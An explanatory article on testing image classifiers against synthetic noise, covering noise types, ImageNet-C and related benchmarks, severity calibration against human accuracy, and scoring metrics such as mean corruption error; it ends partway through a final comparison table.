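# How accurate models differ under different kinds of synthetic noise

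## What a noise test measures

Two image classifiers can each label about 97% of ordinary test images correctly and still respond very differently to noise. *uTHCD-C* (Preethi, Meeradevi and Arun Prakash, 2026) tested classifiers on images of handwritten Tamil characters with random noise added. ConvNeXt's accuracy stayed at 97.8%, while MnasNet's fell to 0.66%, about the same as guessing among the 156 characters.

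A noise test shows how models differ in their response to noise. The tester adds synthetic noise to examples with known labels and counts how many a trained model still labels correctly. The model doesn't change between the clean run and the noisy run, so any loss of accuracy comes from the noise.

### Why clean accuracy is not enough

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "bottle" for a photograph. Its answers depend on a large set of internal numbers called weights. Developers adjust the weights until the program's answers mostly match the correct labels in a training set, a collection of labelled examples. Because a large model can memorise these examples, developers test it on a held-out test set, which they don't use to adjust the weights. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples that the model labels correctly.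 Chance level is the accuracy of guessing. With equally common classes, it is one divided by the number of classes, or 0.64% for 156 classes and 6.25% for 16. With unequal classes, a program that always gives the most common label can score far higher.

The training set and the test set usually come from randomly splitting one collection of images, so they share the same scanners, lighting and kind of background. A high test score shows that the model has found some rule that works for images of this sort, but many different rules may work equally well on them. One rule might rely on the overall shape of a character and another on fine detail along the edge of a stroke. Random speckle could ruin the edge rule and leave the shape rule intact, a difference that clean test images would not reveal. Researchers call inputs that depart from the training source out-of-distribution, and a noise test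 produces them in a controlled way.

Most image models in this field are either convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter uses the same weights at every position, so it can respond to an edge or a texture anywhere in the image. The network has many such layers, each working on the output of the previous one, and the last layer produces a score for every class. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its layers then update every patch with a weighted mix of information from the other patches, so distant parts of the image can affect each other even in the early layers. ConvNeXt and MnasNet are both convolutional, so the difference between the two families cannot explain the Tamil result.

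### Three meanings of "noise robustness"

The phrase covers three properties that need different tests. In the noise test described above, the noise is random, enters the input when the model is already in use, and is not tailored to the model. A cheap camera sensor produces similar noise in poor light.

Adversarial noise is a change, often too small for a person to notice, that an opponent has chosen to make a particular model give a wrong answer. Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, set this problem aside because they considered such noise unlikely to occur in practice. That is reasonable for a document scanner but much less so for a spam filter, which spammers try to evade.

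Label noise means that some of the labels in the training data are wrong, though the images are intact. A test of label noise measures whether a model still learns the right classes. A model can do well on this test and still do very badly on speckled images. Label noise occurs in ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes on which most image models of the 2010s were trained. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that about 6% of ImageNet's labels are plainly wrong.

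Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote down the difference between random and adversarial changes. Let *f* be the classifier, and let *x* and *y* be an image and its correct label, drawn from the source *D*. Clean accuracy is then

$$P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,f(x)=y\,].$$

For random noise, let *c* be a corruption drawn from a set *C*, with probabilities that approximate how often each corruption occurs in the world. Corruption robustness is the accuracy on corrupted images, averaged over the corruptions:

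$$E_{c\sim C}\big[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,f(c(x))=y\,]\,\big].$$

Adversarial robustness replaces the average with the worst case. Let δ be a change added to the image, and let *b* be a small budget that limits its size ‖δ‖. The model gets credit for an image only if no permitted change can make it fail:

$$P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,f(x+\delta)=y \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|<b\,].$$

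Hendrycks and Dietterich print the last formula with the minimum over δ outside the probability. Read literally, their version applies the same δ to every image. The version above lets the attacker choose δ separately for each image, as most attacks do.

The average accuracy depends on what *C* contains, and it can hide a severe failure. A model with 98% accuracy under nine noises and 1% under a tenth averages 88.3%. A test with one noise at one strength estimates a single term of that average. Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy also can't substitute for each other. If every noisy image lay within the budget *b*, worst-case accuracy would be a lower bound on accuracy for those images, but the noise in these tests is usually far larger than any adversarial budget.

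Experiments support this. Geirhos and colleagues examined five versions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, trained to different degrees against adversarial changes. The stronger this training, the less robust the network was to random degradations, and rotating the image by 90 degrees led to a 50% drop in accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich, however, found that an adversarial defence that attackers had already bypassed made a network's answers substantially more stable under small, everyday perturbations. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because these perturbations were mild, while the degradations in the other study were often severe.

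### Why a legible noisy image is a fair test

Noise destroys information, and with enough noise no classifier could succeed. A failure counts against the model only if the noisy image still contains enough information to identify the object. The usual evidence for this is that people can still name the object.

Early studies relied on this argument somewhat informally. In 2016 Dodge and Karam tested four convolutional networks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs under five kinds of degradation: blur, noise, reduced contrast and two forms of compression. The networks performed well under compression and low contrast but poorly under blur and noise. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 90, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, their accuracy averaged less than 20%, although the researchers themselves judged that people could still recognise the images easily.

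Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, recruited 15 people online to sort photographs into ten breeds of dog, and discarded the data of one who scored 8% on clean images. People and networks did about equally well on clean photographs. Under noise and blur, people did far better, even compared with networks that had extra training on the same kind of distortion. Blur hurt people more than noise did, while the opposite was true of the networks. The study's weaknesses were that it used only ten images per breed for each distortion and did not control the participants' screens or viewing time.

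*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with networks, using 82,880 laboratory trials across twelve kinds of distortion. In each trial, a photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed immediately by a noise pattern for another 200. The participant then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car or bottle. The short exposure was meant to make the comparison fairer. The networks pass an image through their layers once, whereas the brain can also feed later results back to earlier stages, and the noise pattern limits this feedback. To get answers from the networks in the same 16 categories, the researchers added up the probabilities that each network gave to the ImageNet classes within a category (all the breeds of dog, for instance) and took the category with the highest sum.

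The study compared people with three pretrained networks, ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet. People and networks performed about equally well on minor colour changes such as conversion to greyscale. People were more robust on all the other distortions, slightly so for low contrast and more so for blur, rotation and uniform noise, in which every pixel shifts by a random amount within fixed bounds. Only five or six people took part in most of the experiments, but each completed more than a thousand trials.

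The networks made many errors, and the errors followed an odd pattern. People spread their answers more or less evenly over the 16 categories even when the images were hard, but under strong uniform noise ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every image. All 16 categories were equally common, so always answering "bottle" would score 6.25%, which is chance level. Accuracy at chance can therefore come from one fixed answer as well as from scattered guesses. Dodge and Karam had seen a similar pattern in their dog experiment, where the networks put most strongly distorted images into one or two breeds.

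Experience may well explain part of the gap between people and the three networks, since people have seen rain, dirt and poor light all their lives, while the networks had trained mostly on clean photographs. Networks that the same team trained on a single distortion beat people on that distortion, though the gain seldom carried over to others. Still, the participants had hardly seen these exact manipulations before, and their success shows that the distorted images contained usable information.

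### What later comparisons show

The 2018 result no longer describes current models. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the laboratory comparison with 90 people, 85,120 trials, 17 sets of altered images and 52 models. The best models were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 sets, including uniform noise. People were still more accurate on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images and images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The largest improvement came from more training data. Standard networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images reached accuracies that no standard network trained on ImageNet's roughly one million images had matched.

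Similar accuracy did not mean similar mistakes. To compare mistakes, the researchers used error consistency, which asks whether two observers fail on the same images more often than their accuracies alone would lead one to expect. With *o* for the observed share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and *e* for the share expected by chance, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{o-e}{1-e}.$$

Two observers with 95% accuracy each and no mistakes in common still agree on 90% of images. This is slightly less than the 90.5% agreement expected by chance, so κ is slightly below zero. On the 12 sets where models led, including uniform noise, the more robust models did not fail on more of the same images as people. High accuracy under noise is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises objects the way a person does.

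The 200-millisecond limit leaves some doubt about who was ahead, since people might do better with more time. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) gave 19 participants 2.5 seconds per image, over 11,400 trials, and compared them with 58 models. They used six deliberately artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. The best model roughly matched the best person on three of the distortions and clearly won on the other three. However, people beat every model at the strongest setting of one distortion, which breaks the image into bent vertical lines. Comparing the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people favours the models a little, but probably not enough to explain the wide margins.

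Li and colleagues built new distortions because the old ones were no longer very new to models trained on images collected from the web, which already include noisy, blurred and heavily compressed pictures. Such a model may do well in an ordinary noise test because its training data contained similar noise, and its score is then a poor guide to how it would handle an unfamiliar kind. This matters a good deal to anyone who reads the score as a sign of general robustness, but hardly at all to someone who only wants to know whether a scanner will work in poor light.

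The human data also help decide which noisy images belong in a test. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the 2021 data and found that people performed above chance in 54 of 65 combinations of distortion and strength. In the other 11, people agreed much less about which images were hard, and the researchers consider these conditions less interesting for comparing models with people. They propose grading difficulty by how far human accuracy falls below its level on clean images, because the settings of a blur filter and a noise generator have no common unit.

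This rule works well for excluding unrecognizable images from a comparison with people, but it is stricter than necessary for testing a model on its own. If people can recognize an image, it must contain the necessary information, but it may still contain that information when they can't. When Li and colleagues trained a large vision transformer directly on their six distortions, its accuracy on images covered with stickers rose from 24.6% to 67.4%, so the covered images contained a lot of useful information that the model had not been using.

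The newest general-purpose models have been compared with people only under blur. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) tested 14 models that take both images and text on photographs at eight levels of blur, and compared them with the four people who had done the same task for the 2021 study. Seven of the models, including Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, lost about as much accuracy to blur as people did, and no model tolerated more blur than people did. Blur was one of the alterations that people still handled better than models in 2021, so the best models appear to have caught up on it. However, four people are a small sample, and the results are weak evidence of how the same models would perform under random noise, because blur removes fine detail while random noise adds it.

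## Choosing the noises and setting their strength

In a noise test, a careless choice of noises or their strengths can determine which model appears most accurate.

Software usually stores each colour channel of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. The formulas below use these numbers divided by 255, so that 0 is black and 1 is white. The original value is *x* and the noisy value is *x̃*. The function "clip" sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1, because an ordinary image file cannot hold values outside this range. Each channel of each pixel gets an independent random draw.

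### Five common noises

Gaussian noise adds a random number from a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ:

$$\tilde{x}=\mathrm{clip}(x+\varepsilon),\qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

It imitates the electronic noise of a camera's sensor and amplifier.

Uniform noise adds a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −*w* and *w*:

$$\tilde{x}=\mathrm{clip}(x+u),\qquad u\sim U[-w,w].$$

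Uniform noise between −*w* and *w* has variance *w*²/3, so *w* = 0.31 gives about the same variance as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.18. The nearest physical equivalent is the rounding error when a device converts a continuous signal to whole numbers. But rounding to 256 levels moves a value on a 0-to-1 scale by at most 0.002, and noise tests use far larger values of *w*, so uniform noise is mainly a laboratory tool.

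Shot noise, or Poisson noise, comes from light itself. Light arrives in separate particles, and a sensor that expects a certain number of them will count a few more or a few less. If λ is the average count for a white pixel, then

$$\tilde{x}=\mathrm{clip}(k/\lambda),\qquad k\sim \mathrm{Poisson}(\lambda x).$$

The variance before clipping is *x*/λ. Bright pixels therefore get more noise than dark ones, and a smaller λ means stronger noise.

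Impulse noise leaves most values alone and destroys the rest. With probability *p* it replaces a value by black or white, each half the time:

$$\tilde{x}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{with probability } p/2\\ 1 & \text{with probability } p/2\\ x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Dead pixels on a sensor and bit errors in a data channel both have this effect. On greyscale images it is usually called salt-and-pepper noise. On colour images the common code applies it to each of the three channels separately, which produces coloured dots. At *p* = 0.09, about a quarter of colour pixels (1 − 0.91³) have at least one channel replaced.

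Speckle noise multiplies the random number by the brightness of the pixel:

$$\tilde{x}=\mathrm{clip}(x+x\varepsilon),\qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,s^2).$$

Radar, ultrasound and laser images have roughly this kind of grain because the reflected waves interfere. Like shot noise, it leaves black pixels black.

### One severity, three different amounts of damage

ImageNet-C, the most widely used corruption suite, has five severity levels for each corruption. Level 3 uses σ = 0.18 for Gaussian noise, λ = 12 for shot noise and *p* = 0.09 for impulse noise. The table gives the expected squared change of a single value, E[(*x̃* − *x*)²], at these settings.

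| Noise at severity 3 | Black (0) | Mid-grey (0.5) | White (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, before clipping | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Gaussian, after clipping | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| Shot, before clipping | 0 | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| Shot, after clipping | 0 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| Impulse | 0.045 | 0.023 | 0.045 |

Before clipping, the mean squared change in a pixel value *x* is σ² for Gaussian noise and *x*/12 for shot noise. Impulse noise replaces each value with black or white with probability 0.09. A mid-grey value moves by 0.5 when replaced, so its mean squared change is 0.09 × 0.25 = 0.0225. A white value changes only when it turns black, which has probability 0.045, and it then moves by 1, so its mean squared change is 0.045.

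Clipping matters most at the ends of the range. A white pixel can't become brighter, so clipping cancels every positive draw and leaves every negative one. This halves the expected squared change, from σ² to σ²/2. It also darkens the pixel on average, since the negative draws no longer have positive ones to balance them:

$$E[\min(\varepsilon,0)]=-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx-0.4\,\sigma.$$

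Gaussian noise with σ = 0.18 darkens a white page by 0.07 on average, or about 18 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, so the page turns grey as well as grainy. It lightens a black background by the same amount.

Different noises with the same severity number can do different amounts of damage. After clipping, impulse noise is the weakest of the three on mid-grey pixels and the strongest on white ones. The images' background therefore affects the result, especially for writing, where most of the image is background. Shot noise on white digits against black changes only the strokes. If the tester inverts the colours, the same noise changes the background and leaves the strokes intact. In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) extended the shot-noise scale far past the usual range, to λ = 0.4, and found that objects on a black background remained recognisable. Gaussian and impulse noise at the top of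 their scales left almost nothing but noise.

The ranking also depends on how the change is measured. Under impulse noise, the expected absolute change is *p*/2 at every brightness, but the expected squared change is twice as large for white pixels as for mid-grey ones. Neither quantity measures how much a given model's accuracy will fall.

### The construction of ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C from 50,000 held-out ImageNet photographs. They chose 15 corruptions in four groups:

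- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption is applied at five severities, which makes 75 test conditions, or 3.75 million images. Where possible, the corruption also varies between images at the same severity. For example, no two photographs have the same fog. The usual summary score is the mean corruption error, which compares a model's errors with those of a reference model.

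The suite stores its images as lightly compressed JPEG files, which lose some fine detail, so every "Gaussian noise" image also contains a little damage from compression. Testers who add the noise themselves and skip the compression will not reproduce the official images exactly.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions, because a model can learn those corruptions without becoming robust in general. They ask anyone who does train on them to say so clearly. Training on other distortions, such as uniform noise, is allowed. The suite also has one spare corruption per group (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning methods without using the test corruptions. Mu and Gilmer (2019) showed the effect of training on test corruptions in *MNIST-C*, where their small network averaged 91.2% on 15 corruptions of handwritten digits. Further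 training on a pool of 31 corruptions that included the tested ones raised this to 97.6%, but when they left the tested corruption out of the pool, the average was only 92.6%.

### Versions for small images

Hendrycks and Dietterich also released versions for smaller images, including CIFAR-10-C, which contains 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. These versions use the same severity numbers, 1 to 5, but with much milder settings. The values below come from YAMLE, a software library with an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code.

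| Noise | Large images | 64 × 64 pixels | 32 × 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (σ) | 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 | 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18 | 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 |
| Shot (λ) | 60, 25, 12, 5, 3 | 250, 100, 50, 30, 15 | 500, 250, 100, 75, 50 |
| Impulse (*p*) | 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.17, 0.27 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.14 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 |
| Speckle (*s*) | 0.15, 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 | 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 | 0.06, 0.10, 0.12, 0.16, 0.20 |

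The strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C, which uses 32-pixel images, is weaker than severity 2 in ImageNet-C, which uses larger ones. Milder settings make sense for small images because they have fewer pixels per object and less detail to lose, but "robust at severity 5" therefore means something quite different on the two benchmarks. An earlier version of the ImageNet-C paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), also warned that results on 32-pixel images do not predict robustness on larger ones.

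MNIST-C applies the same idea to MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. Mu and Gilmer started from 31 corruptions and kept 15, leaving out those that looked alike or caused similar drops in accuracy. They gave each corruption a single severity, tuned so that it lowered the accuracy of convolutional networks while people could still read the digit. The set contains shot and impulse noise but no Gaussian noise. Cohen and Gilmore found that its shot noise matches severity 5 of ImageNet-C, and its impulse noise severity 4, in average absolute change per pixel.

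Noise whose strength was tuned on particular networks can be easier or harder for others. Mu and Gilmer's network scored 95.2% under MNIST-C's impulse noise, while an ordinary convolutional network trained by Cohen and Gilmore scored 41.7%. *RECAP* (2026) uses the name "MNIST-C" for a different set, with the ImageNet-C corruptions at five severities each, so it's worth checking that two published scores come from the same images before comparing them.

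### Resizing and random seeds

Most image models accept only one input size, often 224 × 224 pixels, so the tester has to decide whether to add noise before or after resizing. Resizing changes any noise already in the image. Shrinking an image to half its width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels halves the standard deviation of independent noise, while enlarging an image turns each noisy pixel into a soft blotch. Preethi and colleagues added noise to their Tamil characters at the original 64 × 64 pixels and then enlarged them to 224 × 224, which gave blotches three or four pixels wide. Adding noise with the same σ after enlargement would have given a much finer grain.

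Adding noise before resizing is more realistic when the noise comes from the camera or scanner, because the real system would resize an image that is already noisy. Adding it last gives the tester exact control over what the model receives. Either order can be right, but results from one are not comparable with results from the other. The order of processing steps is also easy to get wrong. TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning toolkit, corrected both the order of cropping and resizing and the file encoding in a later version of its ImageNet-C generator.

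Units cause similar trouble. Preethi and colleagues give σ on the 0-to-255 scale, as 10, 20, 30, 40 and 60. Their strongest setting is 0.24 on a 0-to-1 scale, slightly weaker than severity 4 of ImageNet-C.

The tester should run every model on the same noisy images, either by saving the images once or by fixing the seed, the number from which a program starts generating random draws. The seed should depend on the image, the noise type and the severity. If the program restarts from one seed for every image, all the images get the same noise pattern, and the test measures only the response to that pattern. Preethi and colleagues avoided this by tying each seed to the image's position in the dataset.

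Testing both models on the same draw of noise removes one source of chance and shows whether they fail on the same images. The choice of draw usually matters little when the test set is large. Cohen and Gilmore repeated four comparisons, on 1,500 images each, with three new draws of all the noise. The average gap between the two networks at the five standard severities had a standard deviation across draws of only 0.09 to 0.26 percentage points.

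### Ways to set severity

The simplest way to set a noise's strength is to look at the images. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their severities as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". *SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods for editing a model's internal image features, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. It also shows that the same severity number can affect accuracy differently across noises. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, noticeably lost accuracy from severity 3 under Gaussian noise but only from severity 4 under shot noise. Checking images by eye is quick and catches absurd settings, but two testers may disagree about how much noise is too much.

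Human accuracy is a firmer basis for setting noise strength. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) measured the accuracy of people and three networks at eight widths of uniform noise. The table shows the effect of a width of 0.1.

| | No noise | Width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% |
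| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% |

This is a good setting for a test because people lose only about five points of accuracy, so the images are still legible, and the networks' accuracies differ while staying well above chance. At widths of 0.6 and above, AlexNet and GoogLeNet gave almost every image the same label, so we can no longer tell which of them is better.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, object to fixed settings altogether, because the same setting can do different visual damage to different images. Extra brightness, for instance, hides objects in a bright photograph and reveals them in a dark one. They draw the setting at random from its whole range, then measure the damage to each image with visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the visible information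 survives. The damage *v* is 1 − VIF, with negative values set to zero, so it runs from 0 for an intact image to 1 for a completely ruined one. They plot accuracy against *v*, fit a smooth falling curve *a*(*v*), and take the area under it as the score:

$$R=\int_0^1 a(v)\,dv.$$

By this measure, the five severities of ImageNet-C cover only a small part of the possible range of damage. Data from 7,718 online participants showed that people, unlike networks, respond to the different types of noise in much the same way. A tester could therefore save money by testing people on only one type, but would still have to run the models on all of them. The method's main drawback is that it depends on VIF, which cannot measure changes of shape such as rotation.

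The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) needs neither participants nor a model of vision. It divides the variance of the clean image's pixels by the average squared change, usually on a logarithmic scale in decibels:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{E[(\tilde{x}-x)^2]}.$$

Noise with a fixed σ is much harsher on low-contrast images. Ignoring clipping, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.18 gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 3 decibels on a photograph whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, but about −5 decibels on one with a standard deviation of 0.1. At 0 decibels, the noise is as strong as the image's own variation.

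A common way to avoid clipping is to lower the image's contrast before adding noise. In their 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues reduced every image to 30% contrast before adding uniform noise. All values then lay between 0.35 and 0.65, so no clipping occurred up to a width of 0.35. (At a width of 0.6 it affected 17.2% of pixels, and at 0.9, 44.4%.) But lowering the contrast this much also lowers the SNR by about 10 decibels for the same noise. Even a width of 0.1 is then about as strong, relative to the remaining contrast, as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.19 on the original image.

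SNR is probably the best measure for matching the strength of different noises, provided that the tester computes it on the actual test images after clipping. Matching the noises on a mid-grey pixel is not enough. Impulse noise with *p* = 0.13 and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.18 have the same expected squared change on that pixel, but on a white pixel, after clipping, the impulse noise's is four times as large as the Gaussian noise's. SNR still ignores the pattern of the noise, so human accuracy is the better guide to how strong the strongest noise should be. Table columns have no natural black and white, so noise strength has to be measured relative to the column's own spread.

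### Checking that the steps differ

A corruption with five severity levels may test fewer than five distinct conditions. In the suite by Preethi and colleagues, severities 4 and 5 of the corruption that thins pen strokes use the same setting and produce identical images, so that setting makes up 40% of the stroke-thinning average. Another corruption resizes the image to a given size and back again. The originals are 64 pixels wide, so the first two sizes, 128 and 64 pixels, barely change them. A model that scored 97% on those two steps and 20% on the other three would average 51%, far from its score on any step. Preethi and colleagues disclose both problems. A tester can find such cases beforehand by checking that the average squared change rises with each step.

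The accuracies should be checked separately, since more noise does not always make a task harder, notably for models that answer questions about images. A scale can also leave out the stronger noise a study needs. Cohen and Gilmore found that CIFAR-10-C covered only the mild end of the range they wanted, and extended the ImageNet-C settings from five steps to nine, up to σ = 1.2 and *p* = 0.9.

They also used a noise with a built-in check, which blends the image with pure uniform noise:

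$$\tilde{x}=(1-t)\,x+t\,u,\qquad u\sim U[0,1].$$

The image is intact at *t* = 0 and completely replaced by noise at *t* = 1, where every model must score at chance, apart from small random variation. A score above that range means the test has a mistake, such as clean images in the noisy folder. The blend never needs clipping, but it lowers contrast as it adds noise.

### When two noises test the same weakness

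Gaussian, shot and impulse noise all add fine grain, so a suite with all three may be testing one weakness three times. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) proposed a way to measure this overlap. Two corruptions overlap if training on one makes a model robust to the other.

To compare corruptions 1 and 2, the tester trains three copies of the same network: a standard one on clean images, one with corruption 1 added to half of the training images, and one with corruption 2 added to half of them. All three then take the clean test and both corrupted tests. A network's robustness *R* to a corruption is its accuracy under that corruption divided by its clean accuracy. Writing the network as a superscript (with *S* for the standard one) and the tested corruption as a subscript, the overlapping score is

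$$O=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_2^{1}-R_2^{S}}{R_2^{2}-R_2^{S}}+\frac{R_1^{2}-R_1^{S}}{R_1^{1}-R_1^{S}}\right)\right\}.$$

Each fraction divides the gain from training on the other corruption by the gain from training on the tested one. Suppose the standard network has a robustness of 0.30 to corruption 2, training on corruption 2 raises it to 0.85, and training on corruption 1 raises it to 0.75. The first fraction is then 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. If the second is 0.80, the score is 0.81, and the two corruptions test largely the same thing. A score of 0 means neither kind of training helps with the other corruption. The score becomes unreliable when the standard network already handles one of the corruptions well, because that fraction's denominator is then close to zero.

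Laugros and colleagues computed the score for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions, using 100 of ImageNet's classes and two network designs. This took thirty training runs and two weeks on one graphics processor. The two designs gave very similar results. The three noises overlapped strongly with each other. Noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage fine texture, also overlapped considerably.

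An average over such a suite favours methods that protect against the repeated weakness. Laugros and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with four versions whose training had made them more robust on ImageNet-C. One of these, ANT, lowered the error score by 21 points on the eight most overlapping corruptions (the noises, the blurs and pixelation) but by only 5 points on the other seven. It also did worse than the standard network when a plain square covered part of the image, a corruption that overlaps with none in ImageNet-C. A follow-up, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), uses the score to build suites in which every corruption overlaps with the rest to a similar degree.

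All three noises should still be kept. The score describes how training on a noise affects results on photographs, and a model trained on clean images can still respond very differently to each noise. In Mu and Gilmer's digit test, a network hardened against adversarial changes scored 98.1% under shot noise and 57.5% under impulse noise. The black background probably explains much of the gap, since shot noise leaves it untouched and impulse noise covers it with white dots.

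A sensible compromise is to run all three noises and report each one, but average them into a single noise score before combining it with other corruptions. In a suite of three noises and one blur, noise would then count for half of the total instead of three quarters. Adding a fourth fine-grained noise widens the range less than adding one with a different structure. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) offers several of these, including brown, plasma and Perlin noise, which form smooth patches many pixels wide.

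## Scoring the results so that a collapse shows

A noise test produces a separate accuracy for each type of noise at each severity. Papers often reduce these to one average, which can be high even when the model fails almost completely under one type of noise.

Suppose models A and B both label 98% of clean images correctly, and a tester runs them on four noises at one severity each.

| | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Noise 3 | Noise 4 | Mean |
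|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Model B | 98% | 98% | 98% | 26% | 80% |

Model B loses no accuracy under three of the noises but almost three quarters of its accuracy under the fourth. Model A is the better choice for someone whose scanner produces the fourth noise, while B suits someone who will never encounter it. The mean over all four noises doesn't help either person choose.

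### Scores based on the model's own clean accuracy

Let *a*₀ be a model's clean accuracy and *a*<sub>c,s</sub> its accuracy under corruption *c* at severity *s*. The accuracy drop is the number of percentage points lost in that condition:

$$\Delta_{c,s}=a_0-a_{c,s}.$$

The worst-case drop is the largest of these over the whole suite:

$$\Delta_{\max}=\max_{c,s}\,\Delta_{c,s}.$$

The worst-case drop is the largest drop in accuracy across the tested conditions, not across all possible changes to an image as in adversarial testing. It tends to grow as a suite includes more conditions, so worst-case drops from different suites are not comparable.

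The severe-failure rate is the share of conditions in which the model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy:

$$F=\frac{\text{number of conditions with }\Delta_{c,s}>0.1\,a_0}{\text{number of conditions}}.$$

For models A and B, the threshold is 9.8 points. Model A loses more than that under all four noises and model B under only one, so their severe-failure rates are 100% and 25%. Their worst-case drops are 18 and 72 points. Model B does better on the severe-failure rate and model A on the worst-case drop, because the severe-failure rate counts an 18-point loss the same as a 72-point loss. A tester who reports one score should also report the other.

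Real models can differ in the same way. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) computed both scores for models answering multiple-choice questions about images, tested under 133 altered conditions. On one of its two question sets, Molmo2-8B had the largest worst-case drop of nine models, 33.9 points, but 6 severe failures. InternVL3.5-4B had a smaller worst-case drop, 30.5 points, but 13 severe failures.

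Some researchers report the share of clean accuracy that a model retains, *a*<sub>c,s</sub>/*a*₀, instead of the drop. Averaging this share can hide a collapse too. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compared five video models under six corruptions. On average, V-JEPA 2.1 retained 87.2% of its clean accuracy and its predecessor, V-JEPA 1, 87.4%. Without elastic distortion, which bends the image, the averages were 97.2% and 93.1%. The paper gives both sets of averages and explains that elastic distortion pushes every model's accuracy towards the minimum, so the most accurate model loses the most.

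That explanation seems incomplete. Judging from the two averages, V-JEPA 2.1 retained about 37% of its clean accuracy under elastic distortion, and V-JEPA 1 about 59%. Their accuracies were roughly 29% and 38%, so the newer model also did worse in absolute terms. An average that leaves out elastic distortion hides this weakness.

### Scores based on a reference model

Some corruptions are harder than others for every model. To adjust for this, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of a reference network, for which they chose AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. Writing *E* = 1 − *a* for the error rate, the corruption error (CE) for one corruption is

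$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{ref}}_{c,s}}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these ratios over the *N* corruptions in the suite:

$$\mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c.$$

Researchers usually multiply both by 100, so the reference network scores 100 and lower scores are better. Because the formula adds up the errors at all five severities, a corruption error can hide a collapse that occurs only at the strongest severity.

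A model can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on any image, clean or corrupted. The relative corruption error removes this advantage by first subtracting the clean error *E*₀:

$$\mathrm{relative\ CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{c,s}-E_0\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{ref}}_{c,s}-E^{\text{ref}}_0\right)}.$$

Its average over the corruptions is the relative mCE. Suppose the reference network has 10% error on clean images and 40% under each noise. Model A's corruption errors are then all 20/40, or 50%. Model B's are 5%, 5%, 5% and 185%, which also average 50%.

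| Score | Question it answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy drop | How much accuracy does noise cost on average? | 18 points | 18 points |
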